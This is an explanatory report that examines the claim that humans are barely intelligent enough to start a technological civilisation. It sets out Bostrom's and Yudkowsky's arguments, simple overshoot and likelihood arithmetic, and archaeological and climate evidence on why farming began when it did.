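# Is human intelligence close to the minimum for a technological civilisation? The argument and the evidence

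## The claim that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilisation

Several writers on artificial intelligence think humans are close to the lowest intelligence at which a species can start a technological civilisation, because civilisation began about as soon as evolution produced a species capable of starting one. This report calls this the near-minimum claim. Many people draw nearly the opposite lesson from the fact that humans are, as far as anyone knows, the only species to have built such a civilisation, and take it as a measure of how intelligent humans are.

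The same writers usually also hold the headroom claim, that minds far more capable than any human are physically possible and that evolution or engineering can reach them. People often state the two claims together, but they concern different things, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known wording of this claim comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human minds, he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He denied that humans are the smartest species biology could produce. He argued that they filled the niche because they got there first, which does not require being ideally suited to it.

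Quotation sites give different origins for the sentence. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* and organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* both credit the book. Another collection credits *Science AMA series* (Bostrom, 2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 24 September 2014, and cites "p. 53", although Reddit threads have no page numbers. None of Bostrom's visible answers in an archived copy of the thread contains the sentence, but some replies are collapsed. The book was also published before the session. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) dates its British publication to July, and Bostrom introduced himself on Reddit as the author of a book that was already a bestseller. The book is therefore almost certainly the source, and the Reddit credit is probably a cataloguing error.

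The idea itself is older than the sentence. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with a version by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. Had civilisation been able to develop when humans had lower IQs, Gwern suggested, people would now face the same problems with less intelligence to bring to them. It should therefore surprise nobody that civilisation's problems are hard for humans. A species that found them easy would probably have built civilisation earlier. (The post's author goes on to doubt the idea, and puts the timing down mostly to climate and crops.)

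Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that human intelligence is special mainly because it is the minimum needed to build a computer. Elsewhere he argues that if any smaller modification of a chimpanzee had produced a technological civilisation, we would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence.

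These versions use different thresholds for civilisation. The LessWrong post is about farming and the first cities, while Yudkowsky's remark to Horgan is about computers. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was the heart of a city-state by 3000 BCE, some five thousand years before anyone built an electronic computer. Suppose inborn ability changed little in between. If a computer takes more intelligence than a city, then the people of Ur had more than a city required, and humans were not at the minimum for cities. Anyone who thinks humans were near the minimum for both must therefore believe that a computer takes hardly more inborn intelligence than a city, and that people spent the five thousand years accumulating knowledge.

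### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the abilities to plan, learn, model the world and invent. An IQ score is a poor substitute because it ranks a person against other people and cannot place a chimpanzee or an extinct human relative on the same scale. "Lowest intelligence" is a simplification, since a species can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, and several different mixtures may be just enough for civilisation. The near-minimum claim requires that humans could not have built a civilisation if their abilities had been modestly weaker.

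A technological civilisation here means a society that produces enough food to support specialists, passes its knowledge from one generation to the next, and keeps improving its tools until it has science and machines. Most societies in history did only some of these things. The claim is about the intelligence needed to start such a civilisation, which may well be harder than continuing one, since later generations inherit what earlier ones had to work out.

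The threshold is the lowest intelligence that allows a technological civilisation, given the other necessary conditions. So a highly intelligent marine species without hands or fire could be far above the threshold and still never smelt copper.

The ceiling is the highest capability that physics, or a given kind of hardware, allows. There are therefore several ceilings, and arguments for a low one often concern only the human body. The Conversation's *Give up on developing a “super-brain”* reports two British psychologists' argument that humans could not get any brighter without losing other evolved advantages. They point to higher rates of autism and synaesthesia among people with above-average cognitive function. They may be right about people, but a computer does not have those advantages to lose. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* describes two hard ceilings on natural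 intelligence, the lower of which comes from the need to keep groups of animals stable. This argument is also about what evolution can produce, although the claim in the title is much broader.

### Whose intelligence has to reach the threshold

Intelligence varies within a species, and the average may determine whether the species can build a civilisation, since ordinary people have to learn to plant and store grain and teach their children to do it. But perhaps only a few people need to be clever enough to invent such techniques, and everybody else can copy them. In that case, only the most gifted have to reach the threshold. Population size may also matter most, because a larger population has more ideas and is less likely to lose them when somebody dies.

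These three can change independently. A post at the economics site Econlib (2017) points out that a larger population has a more extreme top end even if its average stays the same. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 IQ points. The most able person will typically be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average in a population of a million, and about 6 in a population of a billion. A thousandfold increase in population therefore raises the top by only 1.25 standard deviations, or 19 points, but multiplies the number of people above any given level of ability by a thousand.

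Raising the average, by contrast, greatly increases the number of people at the top. If a whole population of one million moved up by one standard deviation, the number of people more than 4 standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 32 to about 1,350. A bell curve is unreliable that far from the average, so the exact figures can't be trusted, but the general pattern probably holds.

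Much depends on which of the three was holding civilisation back. If it was the number of minds, then a better food supply could have made civilisation possible without any change in human brains, and the near-minimum claim would be wrong about individual intelligence. Many things can make groups more capable without better brains. *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists writing, printing, trade, and populations that are larger or in closer contact among them. The number of minds at work can also fall well short of the number alive. Econlib gives the example of women in earlier centuries, who had little chance to show what they could do. The same post claims that the best thinkers of the past seem as brilliant as the best modern ones, despite coming from smaller populations. This is only an impression, but it fits a history in which knowledge and numbers grew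 while brains stayed much the same.

In a line collected by organism.earth, Bostrom treats the gap between a dull person and a clever one as tiny on any scale not drawn up by humans. If so, when comparing species, it hardly matters whether the average or the most gifted members have to reach the threshold for civilisation. This holds only if the threshold lies below the human range, because within that range even a tiny gap could decide whether a species reaches it.

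### Two claims, four possible worlds

The threshold for civilisation (*T*), the human level (*H*) and the ceiling (*C*) can be placed on one scale of intelligence. Humans started a civilisation, so *T* is no higher than *H*, and *H* can be no higher than *C*. The near-minimum claim is that *H* − *T* is small, and the headroom claim is that *C* − *H* is large. The arithmetic doesn't link the two distances, so it allows all four combinations of the claims being true or false.

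| | Much room above humans | Little room above humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans near the minimum** | Humans only just managed to start a civilisation, and evolution or engineering could go on to minds far beyond theirs. | Starting a civilisation is so demanding that only minds close to the best possible can do it, and humans just qualify. |
| **Humans well above the minimum** | A much duller species could have started a civilisation given the right conditions, and humans are still far below what is possible. | Humans had ability to spare long before they farmed, and no later mind will be much more capable. |

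Bostrom and Yudkowsky both believe that humans are close to the minimum intelligence for a technological civilisation, and that intelligence could go far beyond the human level. Neither claim entails the other. People forget that humans could be close to both the minimum and the maximum, as they would be if the minimum (*T*) were 98, human intelligence (*H*) 100 and the maximum (*C*) 103, in any units. If *T* were 20 and *C* 10,000, humans would be far above the minimum and still far below the maximum.

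Technically Exists' 2018 blog post *How intelligent are we?* shows where the extra premise usually comes in. The post first presents the near-minimum claim as the reason to believe in headroom, and later adds that the minimum for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows. This amounts to saying that the distance from *T* to *C* is large. If it is, headroom does follow, because a species near the bottom of a wide interval has most of the interval above it. But the argument then assumes that the interval is wide, which is most of what a doubter wanted it to establish.

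The gap between the least intelligence a civilisation needs and the most that is possible could conceivably be narrow for a brain made of neurons, which a foraging ape has to feed and give birth to. Civilisation may need language, long planning and abstract thought all at once, and a brain that manages all of them may already strain what such a body can support. For machines, a narrow gap would be a remarkable coincidence, because the demands of growing barley and keeping accounts have no obvious connection with the physical limits of computing. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, makes the weaker point that no natural law requires humans to be as intelligent as they could be. That is true, but the absence of such a law is not evidence that greater intelligence is possible. That evidence has to come from brains and machines themselves.

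The position in the bottom row also has defenders. Scientific American's *Homo (Sans) Sapiens* describes the geneticist Gerald Crabtree's view that human intelligence peaked among hunter-gatherers, who could die if they aimed a spear badly, and that the 2,000 to 5,000 genes behind it have been slowly decaying since people moved into cities. If Crabtree is right, this would count against the near-minimum claim, because humans would have had enough intelligence for civilisation well before anyone built a city, and something else must have delayed them. It would not rule out intelligence far above the human level, since a species past its own peak can still be a long way below the maximum possible. Crabtree infers the decline from the expected effect of weaker selection on genes, so his case needs a measured decline to support it.

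### Why forecasters care

There is a tempting argument that machine progress will level off near the human mark. Evolution worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years, and the best general thinker it produced is a human being, so perhaps that is about as good as thinking gets. The near-minimum claim takes away the force of this. If culture, which moves much faster than evolution, took over as soon as brains were barely good enough, then the human level is only where evolution happened to be at the time. Nothing then marks it as a place where machines should stop. (They might still slow down there for reasons of their own, for instance because they learn from what humans have written.)

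The forecast requires only that the limit on machine intelligence be well above the human level, which could be true even if humans are far above the minimum for civilisation. The claim that humans are near that minimum removes one reason to doubt that the limit is so high, but it provides no positive evidence. Technically Exists mentions genetic engineering and links between brains and computers as further reasons to care about the claim, but these depend at least partly on a different limit, how much better a biological brain can get. The reading-group notes include the possibility that genetic technologies could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

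Yudkowsky also told Horgan that the level of intelligence at which software can strongly improve itself should not be far above the human level, because humans can already do computer science. If he is right, machines would reach the human level at about the point where their own work starts to speed up their progress.

What happens next depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, which neither claim determines. Suppose an improvement of size *δ* makes a system clever enough to find a further improvement of size *kδ*. If *k* stays constant below 1, the gains shrink and add up to *δ*/(1 − *k*), which is only twice the original improvement when *k* = 0.5. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the one before, and the result is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*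 treats this return on reinvested thinking as the key issue. A high ceiling leaves room for a long run of growing gains but does not cause one, and a low ceiling would end the run early even if the first gains were large.

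## How the first-threshold argument works

The case for placing humans near the minimum is mostly about timing. Intelligence crept upward for millions of years, civilisation began when some species finally had enough of it, and everything since has happened too fast for brains to change much. This is the first-threshold argument, and it has five premises:

1. Intelligence rose gradually among the ancestors of humans.
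2. A species needs some minimum level of intelligence to start a technological civilisation.
3. Intelligence was the bottleneck, meaning that all the other necessary conditions were already there when our ancestors reached that level.
4. Once they had reached it, culture grew much faster than genes change.
5. The last evolutionary step, which carried them over the line, was small.

If all five hold, people who find themselves living in a civilisation are only slightly more intelligent than the minimum.

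Technically Exists gives the fullest version of the argument. In its account, the brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years and major structural changes to evolve into chimpanzee brains. Evolving from chimpanzee brains to human brains took only about 5 million years and minor changes. (The real starting point for this second step was the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.) Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. The time since then is about a quarter of one per cent of the 5 million years, which is little time for human intelligence to have evolved further.

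The history of grain storage gives some evidence of the pace of culture, on which the post has no data. According to *How minimal is our intelligence?*, people kept grain in crude stone pits in 9500 BCE. By 6000 BCE they had buildings with raised floors and sealed ceramic containers, which could hold 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. At 25 years per generation, this change took 140 generations. Genes can change a little in that time, but genetic change isn't needed to explain the better storage.

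The conclusion needs each premise for a different reason. Humans can only be close to a minimum level of intelligence if there is one. If intelligence rose gradually, some generation was just short of that level, and if the last step was small, its descendants were just above it. If intelligence was the bottleneck, civilisation began at that point, rather than a hundred thousand years later when intelligence had risen further. Because culture develops much faster than intelligence evolves, people today are still about as intelligent as the first farmers.

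The argument needs a separate premise that the last step was small, because a gradual rise can still end in a jump. James Miles, writing in Philosophy Now, thinks there was a jump. He follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language among the eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside the origin of sexual reproduction. Miles concludes that human intelligence does not lie on the same scale as the cleverness of other primates. If one change took our ancestors from well below the threshold to well above it, they could have started a civilisation at the first opportunity and still have had much more intelligence than it required.

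Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) offers a partial check on this. It uses a model in which evolution must pass several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread across the billions of years available. The 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor are about a thousandth of that period, so they probably include at most one hard step, which could be language. But the model only covers how improbable a step was, which is a poor guide to how much it raised intelligence, since a very improbable mutation might add little and a large increase might evolve easily.

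### The overshoot formula

The premises fit into one line of arithmetic:

*H* = *T* + *s* + *v* × (*W* + *t*)

*H* and *T* are the human level and the threshold, as before. *s* is the size of the last step, *v* is the rate at which intelligence evolves, *W* is the time the species spent above the threshold waiting for other conditions, and *t* is the time since civilisation began. Everything to the right of *T* is overshoot. Only the part of the last step beyond the threshold counts, so *s* is the most that the step can contribute. For example, if the threshold is 100, a species that goes from 98 to 103 takes a step of 5 but overshoots by 3.

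Take an invented scale on which the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees scores 0 and the threshold is 100. Suppose that evolution adds one point every 10,000 years, that the last step was 0.3 points, and that civilisation began 12,000 years ago. If there was no waiting, *W* is 0 and

*H* = 100 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 101.5.

Humans are then barely past the minimum, as the argument claims. Now suppose that the species had to wait 300,000 years for something else, perhaps a climate in which farming paid. Then

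*H* = 100 + 0.3 + 31.2 = 131.5.

In this case, intelligence has risen past the minimum by almost a quarter of its total increase since our ape ancestors. Yet to its members the civilisation looks the same, because it still began 12,000 years ago and grew at the same speed. Its rapid growth is therefore no evidence that the wait between reaching the minimum and starting a civilisation was short.

Yudkowsky's remark about having this conversation at a lower level of intelligence also assumes that a species starts a civilisation as soon as it is clever enough. In the second calculation, the species was clever enough at 100 but didn't start one then, so the conversation takes place at 131.5.

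A long wait weakens the argument only if intelligence keeps rising in the meantime. If intelligence rose by 100 points at a steady rate over 5 million years, it gained one point every 50,000 years, and a wait of 300,000 years would add 6 points instead of 30. If intelligence had stopped rising, the wait would add nothing, and humans could have gone a very long time without farming and still not be far above the threshold.

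It is hard to guess *v* from first principles. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence can require more energy and slow maturation, and that short-lived animals have less time to benefit from learning, so selection for intelligence can easily stall. But *New report*, the post that announced Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that extra brain was bringing increasing benefits, presumably because its wiring had improved. In that case, evolution was speeding up as our ancestors neared the threshold, and an average over 5 million years would be too low. Ancient DNA can help settle this for recent millennia.

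The rate can also be negative. If Crabtree is right that human intelligence has declined since people moved into cities, the overshoot has been shrinking. People today could even be below the level needed to start a technological civilisation, if sustaining one takes less intelligence.

### When starting is partly luck

A real threshold is probably gradual. Someone has to notice that spilled seed grows, and someone else has to care enough to start planting it too. A very intelligent population might go a long time without either happening. Greater intelligence would therefore raise the chance of a civilisation starting in any given period, but would not guarantee it.

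Suppose that a species at level 100 has a 1 per cent chance every thousand years of making the discoveries that set off a civilisation, and that each further 10 points multiplies the chance by ten. A species that stayed at 100 would wait 100,000 years on average. One that stayed at 90 would wait a million years, and one at 110 only 10,000. A species that climbs one point every 10,000 years passes through all these levels, and the probability that it has started by the time it reaches level *x* is about

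1 − exp(−0.43 × 10^((*x* − 100)/10)).

Half of all such species would have started by level 102, and four out of five would start somewhere between 94 and 107.

On this view Bostrom's phrase "stupidest possible" cannot be exactly right, because a species at 80 also has some chance of starting a civilisation. The argument still supports the looser claim that species which start civilisations mostly do so within a fairly narrow band of intelligence, and that humans are probably in it. The band's width depends on how steeply the odds of starting one rise with intelligence. If it took 50 points to multiply those odds by ten, the band would be five times as wide, about 67 points, and humans' having started a civilisation would be little evidence of how intelligent a species has to be.

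Slow evolution also strengthens the argument here. If evolution is ten times slower, the band keeps its width but moves down by 10 points, because the species spends ten times as long at each level and so gets ten times as many chances there.

If luck mattered much, there should also be failed starts. *How minimal is our intelligence?* mentions "false dawns", cultures that had some of the same ingredients as Ur but failed to spread. A commenter objected that conquerors destroy their rivals' records and take credit for their inventions, so a false dawn may only be a civilisation that lost a war. The author replied that a victor can erase a written name much more easily than the remains of a city that stood for a thousand years. That seems right for large cities, but less so for villages and small towns, where most of the early discoveries must have happened and where a promising start could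 disappear without anyone now being able to tell.

### A threshold that falls

The threshold *T* can also move. It falls as cumulative culture (knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to) builds up. A band of thirty people with a few stone tools would need extraordinary minds to develop metalworking, while a large population with nets, pottery, boats and a good knowledge of plants might do it with ordinary ones.

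In a hypothetical example, a species' intelligence stays at 100 while the threshold for civilisation starts at 130 and falls by one point every 5,000 years as knowledge and population grow. After 150,000 years the threshold reaches 100 and civilisation begins. Measured against the threshold at that date, the overshoot is zero and the near-minimum claim looks true. But a species at 90 that accumulated knowledge at the same rate would have started a civilisation 50,000 years later. If the threshold can fall as far as 70, a species at 70 can also start one, provided that it survives for 300,000 years. Humans, at 100, would then be 30 points above the lowest intelligence at which a species can start a civilisation if it survives long enough.

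So a falling threshold makes the near-minimum claim ambiguous. It can mean that humans started about as soon as they could with the knowledge and numbers they had, or that a much less intelligent species could never have started. The forecasters' argument requires at least the first, since it relies on culture having overtaken evolution as soon as it could. Bostrom's wording, "stupidest possible", suggests the second, stronger claim.

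There must be some minimum intelligence, since a species that forgets as fast as it learns accumulates no knowledge. The rate at which the threshold falls therefore also depends partly on intelligence, and the less intelligent species in the example would probably have fallen more than 50,000 years behind, though nobody knows how much more.

### Only a civilisation can ask

The fact that humans started a civilisation doesn't show how hard it is to start one. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by comparing a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that its ancestors evolved human-level intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, because only species that evolved such intelligence can ask how likely it was to evolve. Likewise,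 whoever asks about the threshold belongs to a species that reached it. The species must therefore once have been at or above *T*, but it may have been well above it.

The size of the effect depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The fact that humans evolved then favours neither universe. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. The universe with easy intelligence would then be 10^1000 times as likely as the other, if you thought them equally likely to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same rule makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like yourself as soon as you give that idea any positive probability,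 which is hard to accept. Even if you accept the rule, it favours the existence of many civilisations like ours, all of which could have a large overshoot.

Some other species offer evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. According to the online essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, their intelligence must have evolved *independently* of ours, not just *separately*. Gorillas and chimpanzees are close to ancestors of ours that had to be fairly intelligent for us to be here, so their intelligence is not further evidence. Octopuses are much better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom date their last common ancestor with humans to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still came to use tools, as did crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago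 respectively.

That still leaves the gap between crow and human intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from there, or it may be a hard step that almost no lineage takes. The wormlike ancestor may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all its clever descendants benefited from the same luck.

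The absence of a second technological species on Earth doesn't settle which of these is right, because the first such species hinders others from developing. Humans have taken the niche of dominant toolmaker and caused mass extinctions, in which Shulman and Bostrom include all the other hominids. Most civilisations would therefore find themselves without equals, even if many other species might have developed technology given another few million years.

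### What the argument leaves open

The ceiling, *C*, does not appear in the overshoot formula. It could be a little above the human level or a million times higher, and civilisation would have begun at the same time and in the same way.

Technically Exists tries to infer something about the upper limit on intelligence from when civilisation began. A gradual rise in intelligence was unlikely to end at exactly the moment civilisation started, so perhaps human intelligence could have evolved further. This is reasonable if intelligence was still rising when people began to farm. But it shows only that the next small step was possible, because a lineage can keep improving right up to its limit. If the rise had stopped long before farming, there is no coincidence to explain.

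Miles starts from much the same mechanism but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that once brains were complex enough for shared concepts, culture took over holding groups together and natural selection had nothing left to act on. He says the same would happen to any intelligent species, so evolved minds can never get beyond roughly the human level. The premise that selection stopped is doubtful, because selection continues as long as some people have more surviving children than others for partly genetic reasons. Even if the premise were true, it would limit only evolution and would not prevent engineers from producing greater intelligence.

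Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* addresses a better question for this purpose, whether the human brain is close to a hard limit on how much information neurons can process. The answer depends on facts about neurons, and knowing when farming began doesn't help to find it.

### How to weigh an observation

Almost any observation is compatible with both sides of these disputes, so the useful question is how much more probable it is on one side than on the other. This is the likelihood ratio. For an observation *E* and two rival hypotheses *A* and *B*, it is

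P(*E* if *A* is true) / P(*E* if *B* is true).

You multiply your prior odds of *A* over *B* by this ratio to get your updated odds. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by echoes. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. You then learn that it exists on Earth. This had a probability of 0.01 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second, so the ratio is 100 in favour of echolocation being common. The calculation works because humans could have existed on a planet without echolocation. By contrast, anyone in a position to ask is certain to find that human civilisation exists, whether the overshoot is large or small. Under the self-sampling assumption, the ratio is therefore 1 and the odds don't change.

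Now suppose that people with modern brains went a very long time without farming. Say, for illustration, that such a delay has a probability of 0.2 if humans are near the minimum and 0.6 if they are well above it. The delay is then three times as likely if humans are well above the minimum. Someone who thought the near-minimum claim 50 per cent likely should drop to 25 per cent, and someone who began at 80 per cent should drop to about 57. The delay would be substantial evidence against the claim, but would not refute it.

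You can multiply the ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent once you assume a hypothesis. For example, if ten peoples took up farming after the same change in climate, those cases are not ten independent tests.

The headroom claim needs separate evidence. A contributor to a discussion at Econlib lists human products that go far beyond anything in the biological world, including radar, fibre-optic cable, encryption and interplanetary spacecraft. If evolution usually stopped close to the physical limits, such a list ought to be short. But the list includes only successes, and a fair test would also count the things animals still do better. The same discussion includes a more direct argument about brains. Human intelligence varies with brain size, and ten times as many neurons would be far outside the observed range, so a machine could go well past the human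 range just by having more of what already varies between people. This is suggestive, but it assumes that extra neurons keep helping at sizes nobody has tested.

The table gives the predictions that should separate each claim from its denial.

| Claim | Evidence | Expected if the claim is true | Expected if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-minimum | Timing of farming | Farming follows soon after people become intelligent enough for it. | People who are intelligent enough go without farming for a long time, and begin when some other condition changes. |
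| Near-minimum | Rates of cognitive evolution | Intelligence changes too slowly to have risen far between the threshold and today. | Intelligence rises fast enough, over a long enough wait, to take humans well past the threshold. |
| Near-minimum | Other species | Species modestly less intelligent than humans get nowhere near civilisation, even with hands, language, numbers and a good climate. | Some less intelligent species have most of what civilisation takes, and lack only a condition such as numbers or climate. |
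| Headroom | Evolved designs | Engineers beat evolved designs by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in capability, at least where biology's materials were the limit. | Evolved designs are close to the physical limits, and engineers do little better than match them. |
| Headroom | AI progress | Systems pass the best humans at one kind of task after another and keep improving. | Progress flattens out near the best human level, even with more computing power and on tasks where there is no human work to copy. |

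## Whether intelligence was the last thing missing

Archaeology can test the premise that intelligence was the bottleneck, because it shows how long people much like us lived before they began farming, and what had changed by then.

### The dates

Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) dates our species to roughly 300,000 years ago, and the first clear signs of symbolic thought and elaborate toolmaking to only about 77,000 years ago. The table below takes its dates for the glacial periods and the first cities from *How minimal is our intelligence?*. The remaining dates come from Feynman and Ruzmaikin's *Climate Stability and the Origin of Agriculture* and from Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger's *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001). The Pleistocene was the epoch of the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period since.

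| Years ago | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | The earliest known *Homo sapiens* lived. |
| 130,000 to 110,000 | The last interglacial, a warm period between two glacial ones, came and went without any known farming. |
| 110,000 to 12,000 | The last glacial period. |
| About 55,000 | People began the migration out of Africa that settled the other continents. |
| 14,500 to 12,900 | During a warm spell, the Natufians of the Levant (the eastern shore of the Mediterranean) lived in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. |
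| 12,900 to 11,600 | Glacial conditions returned in a cold spell called the Younger Dryas, and the Natufians went back to a wandering life. |
| 11,600 | The Holocene began. |
| 10,600 to 10,000 | People in the Levant were growing domesticated wheat. |
| 10,000 to 9,000 | People in China were growing domesticated rice, and people in the Andes and Amazon region squash. |
| About 9,000 | People in Mexico domesticated maize. |
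| 5,000 | Ur, a trading village a thousand years earlier, was the heart of a city-state. |

Farming began independently in several places. Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, counts at least seven between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago: the Fertile Crescent, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. Washington University in St. Louis' *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (2018) gives at least a dozen. (The number depends on whether people who grew a new crop had invented farming or had borrowed the idea from their neighbours.)

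These dates are very unlikely to fall so close together by luck. Feynman and Ruzmaikin take the people who painted the Chauvet cave in France, about 30,000 years ago, as a cautious date by which humans had the mental abilities for farming. There have been six periods of 5,000 years since then. If farming had begun in each of four regions in a random one of these periods, the chance of all four falling in the same period would be 1 in 216. This calculation assumes that farming was equally likely to begin in any period. Steady growth in knowledge or population everywhere would also have made later dates more likely, so the clustering alone doesn't prove that the climate was responsible.

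The separate beginnings of farming are a serious problem for the idea that intelligence was the bottleneck. When farming started, the ancestors of the first farmers in the Andes and in sub-Saharan Africa had lived largely apart for more than 40,000 years. If both groups inherited the necessary intelligence from common ancestors, people had it for more than 40,000 years before anybody farmed. Otherwise, the populations evolved it separately and all happened to reach the same level within the same few thousand years. That is very hard to believe, so intelligence was almost certainly not the last thing missing for farming.

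People on both sides of the Atlantic also built cities independently, so the same problem comes up if we treat farming as only a preliminary and place the real threshold at cities or science.

### What changed with the climate

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible in the last glacial period. Large areas were dry. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow less with less carbon dioxide. The worst problem was probably the extremely erratic weather. Off California, the sea temperature swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, while in the Holocene it has moved by about 2°C. Greenland ice contains traces of warm and cold spikes that lasted only a decade or two.

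Even today, a country may lose around 10 per cent of its crops to bad weather. In the glacial period, the floods and droughts that farmers now see once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can get a village through the winter but not through several failed harvests in a row. A village that had put all its work into one or two crops could not switch, as foragers could, to whichever plants were doing well that year.

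People also need time to become farmers. Feynman and Ruzmaikin estimate that domesticating a single cereal takes a few centuries, and that the whole change to a farming society in the Levant took about 2,000 years. People had to find legumes to replace the meat they no longer ate, tame animals, build permanent houses and invent new tools. If the climate changed every few centuries, the wild plants would have died out locally or moved elsewhere before people had learned to live on them.

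An older theory holds that slow population growth eventually forced people to farm. Richerson and colleagues object that populations grow too quickly for this. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, a population would grow about 22,000-fold in 10,000 years, so foragers must have run short of land repeatedly, long before anyone farmed. Once farming was possible, however, competition did help it spread. Farmers get more food from the same land, so they outnumber their neighbours and push them out.

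### Tests of the climate explanation

The Younger Dryas cold period was a small natural experiment. The Natufians, who had settled when the climate improved, became nomadic again when it worsened. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so a lack of it can't explain why they gave up settled life. Some archaeologists think the cold instead drove the Natufians to plant the first crops. But according to Feynman and Ruzmaikin, nobody has found domesticated plants from the Younger Dryas, and the first ones appear soon after it ended.

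Warmth alone was not enough to start farming. Feynman and Ruzmaikin count nine other sudden warmings in the last 40,000 years, none of which led to it. They also point out that the four regions they studied had very different climates and crops. No particular temperature or amount of rain could have triggered farming in all four, but a long period of stable climate could have.

Kavanagh, Vilela and colleagues (2018), in *Hindcasting global population densities reveals forces enabling the origin of agriculture*, estimated how many people lived in different regions in the past. They found that conditions in every known centre of domestication were improving, and favoured denser populations, when domestication began there. This counts against the idea that hunger drove people to farm. But the model doesn't show whether the first farmers lived in comfortable, settled communities or in outlying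 groups, as Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* notes. The result also fits the view that farming depended on population growth, which the climate only made possible.

Matranga objects to most climate theories because some places near the equator had been warm enough for tens of thousands of years and still had no farmers. (Low carbon dioxide would answer part of this objection, since it held back plants everywhere.) He thinks a change in the Earth's orbit triggered farming by making the seasons differ more. In his model, a band can spend the summer on a hill and the winter in a valley. For example, the hill might provide 1.5 units of food in summer and 0.5 in winter, and the valley 0.6 in winter. If the band moves, it eats 1.5 and then 0.6, or 2.1 in total. If it stays on the hill and stores food, it eats 1 in each season, or 2 in total. Matranga assumes that an extra unit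 of food matters more to people who have little, so the band prefers to stay although it eats less. Once people live beside their stores all year, farming requires only a fairly small further change.

Some evidence for this comes from bones. Children who starve and then recover often have thin lines in their long bones where growth stopped and restarted. In the central Ohio Valley, wandering foragers had an average of 11 such lines, while their farming descendants had four, although the farmers were about three centimetres shorter.

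Matranga also finds that places with stronger seasons took up farming earlier. An extra 8°C of difference between summer and winter temperatures goes with a start 1,000 to 1,500 years sooner, depending on the calculation. He has only seven cases of independent invention, so his estimates for those are much less secure.

The first farmers ate worse than foragers, so foragers with plenty of game had good reason not to farm, even if they were intelligent enough to. The long wait before farming began is therefore only weak evidence that people lacked the intelligence for it.

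### The warm period in which nobody farmed

The last interglacial is the main difficulty for explanations based on climate alone. *Homo sapiens* had already existed for well over 150,000 years, and the glaciers had retreated, but archaeologists have found no farming from that time.

The climate may still have been worse than now. In Antarctic ice records, each of the last four interglacials appears as a short peak of warmth, unlike the long plateau of the Holocene. But Richerson and colleagues also mention records that suggest a calm period from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, which would have been five times as long as farming needed. Carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years. Northern seasons were also stronger around 127,000 years ago than at the start of the Holocene, because the Earth's orbit was more elongated. Matranga's trigger was therefore present too, and something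 besides climate was probably missing.

Richerson and colleagues think the people of the time were very likely neither cognitively nor culturally capable of farming. If they are right, this is the best archaeological evidence that humans crossed the threshold fairly recently. But they infer it from the simple artefacts these people left, which may be simple only because there was little to learn from others. They also believed that people with modern bodies had only just appeared, but later finds have more than doubled the estimated age of our species.

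*How minimal is our intelligence?* attributes the timing of civilisation to diet, crops and climate rather than intelligence. Brains need a fatty acid called DHA, which early humans are supposed to have got from the fish of African lakes and rivers. They could not leave these wet areas and settle in the Fertile Crescent until a new gene, about 80,000 years ago, let them make DHA from other foods. The Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of grains because three continents meet nearby, and its long dry summers favoured plants with large seeds that keep well. Pottery was already old by the time people needed it to store grain. On this account, even people with all of today's genes for intelligence would not have started civilisation much sooner.

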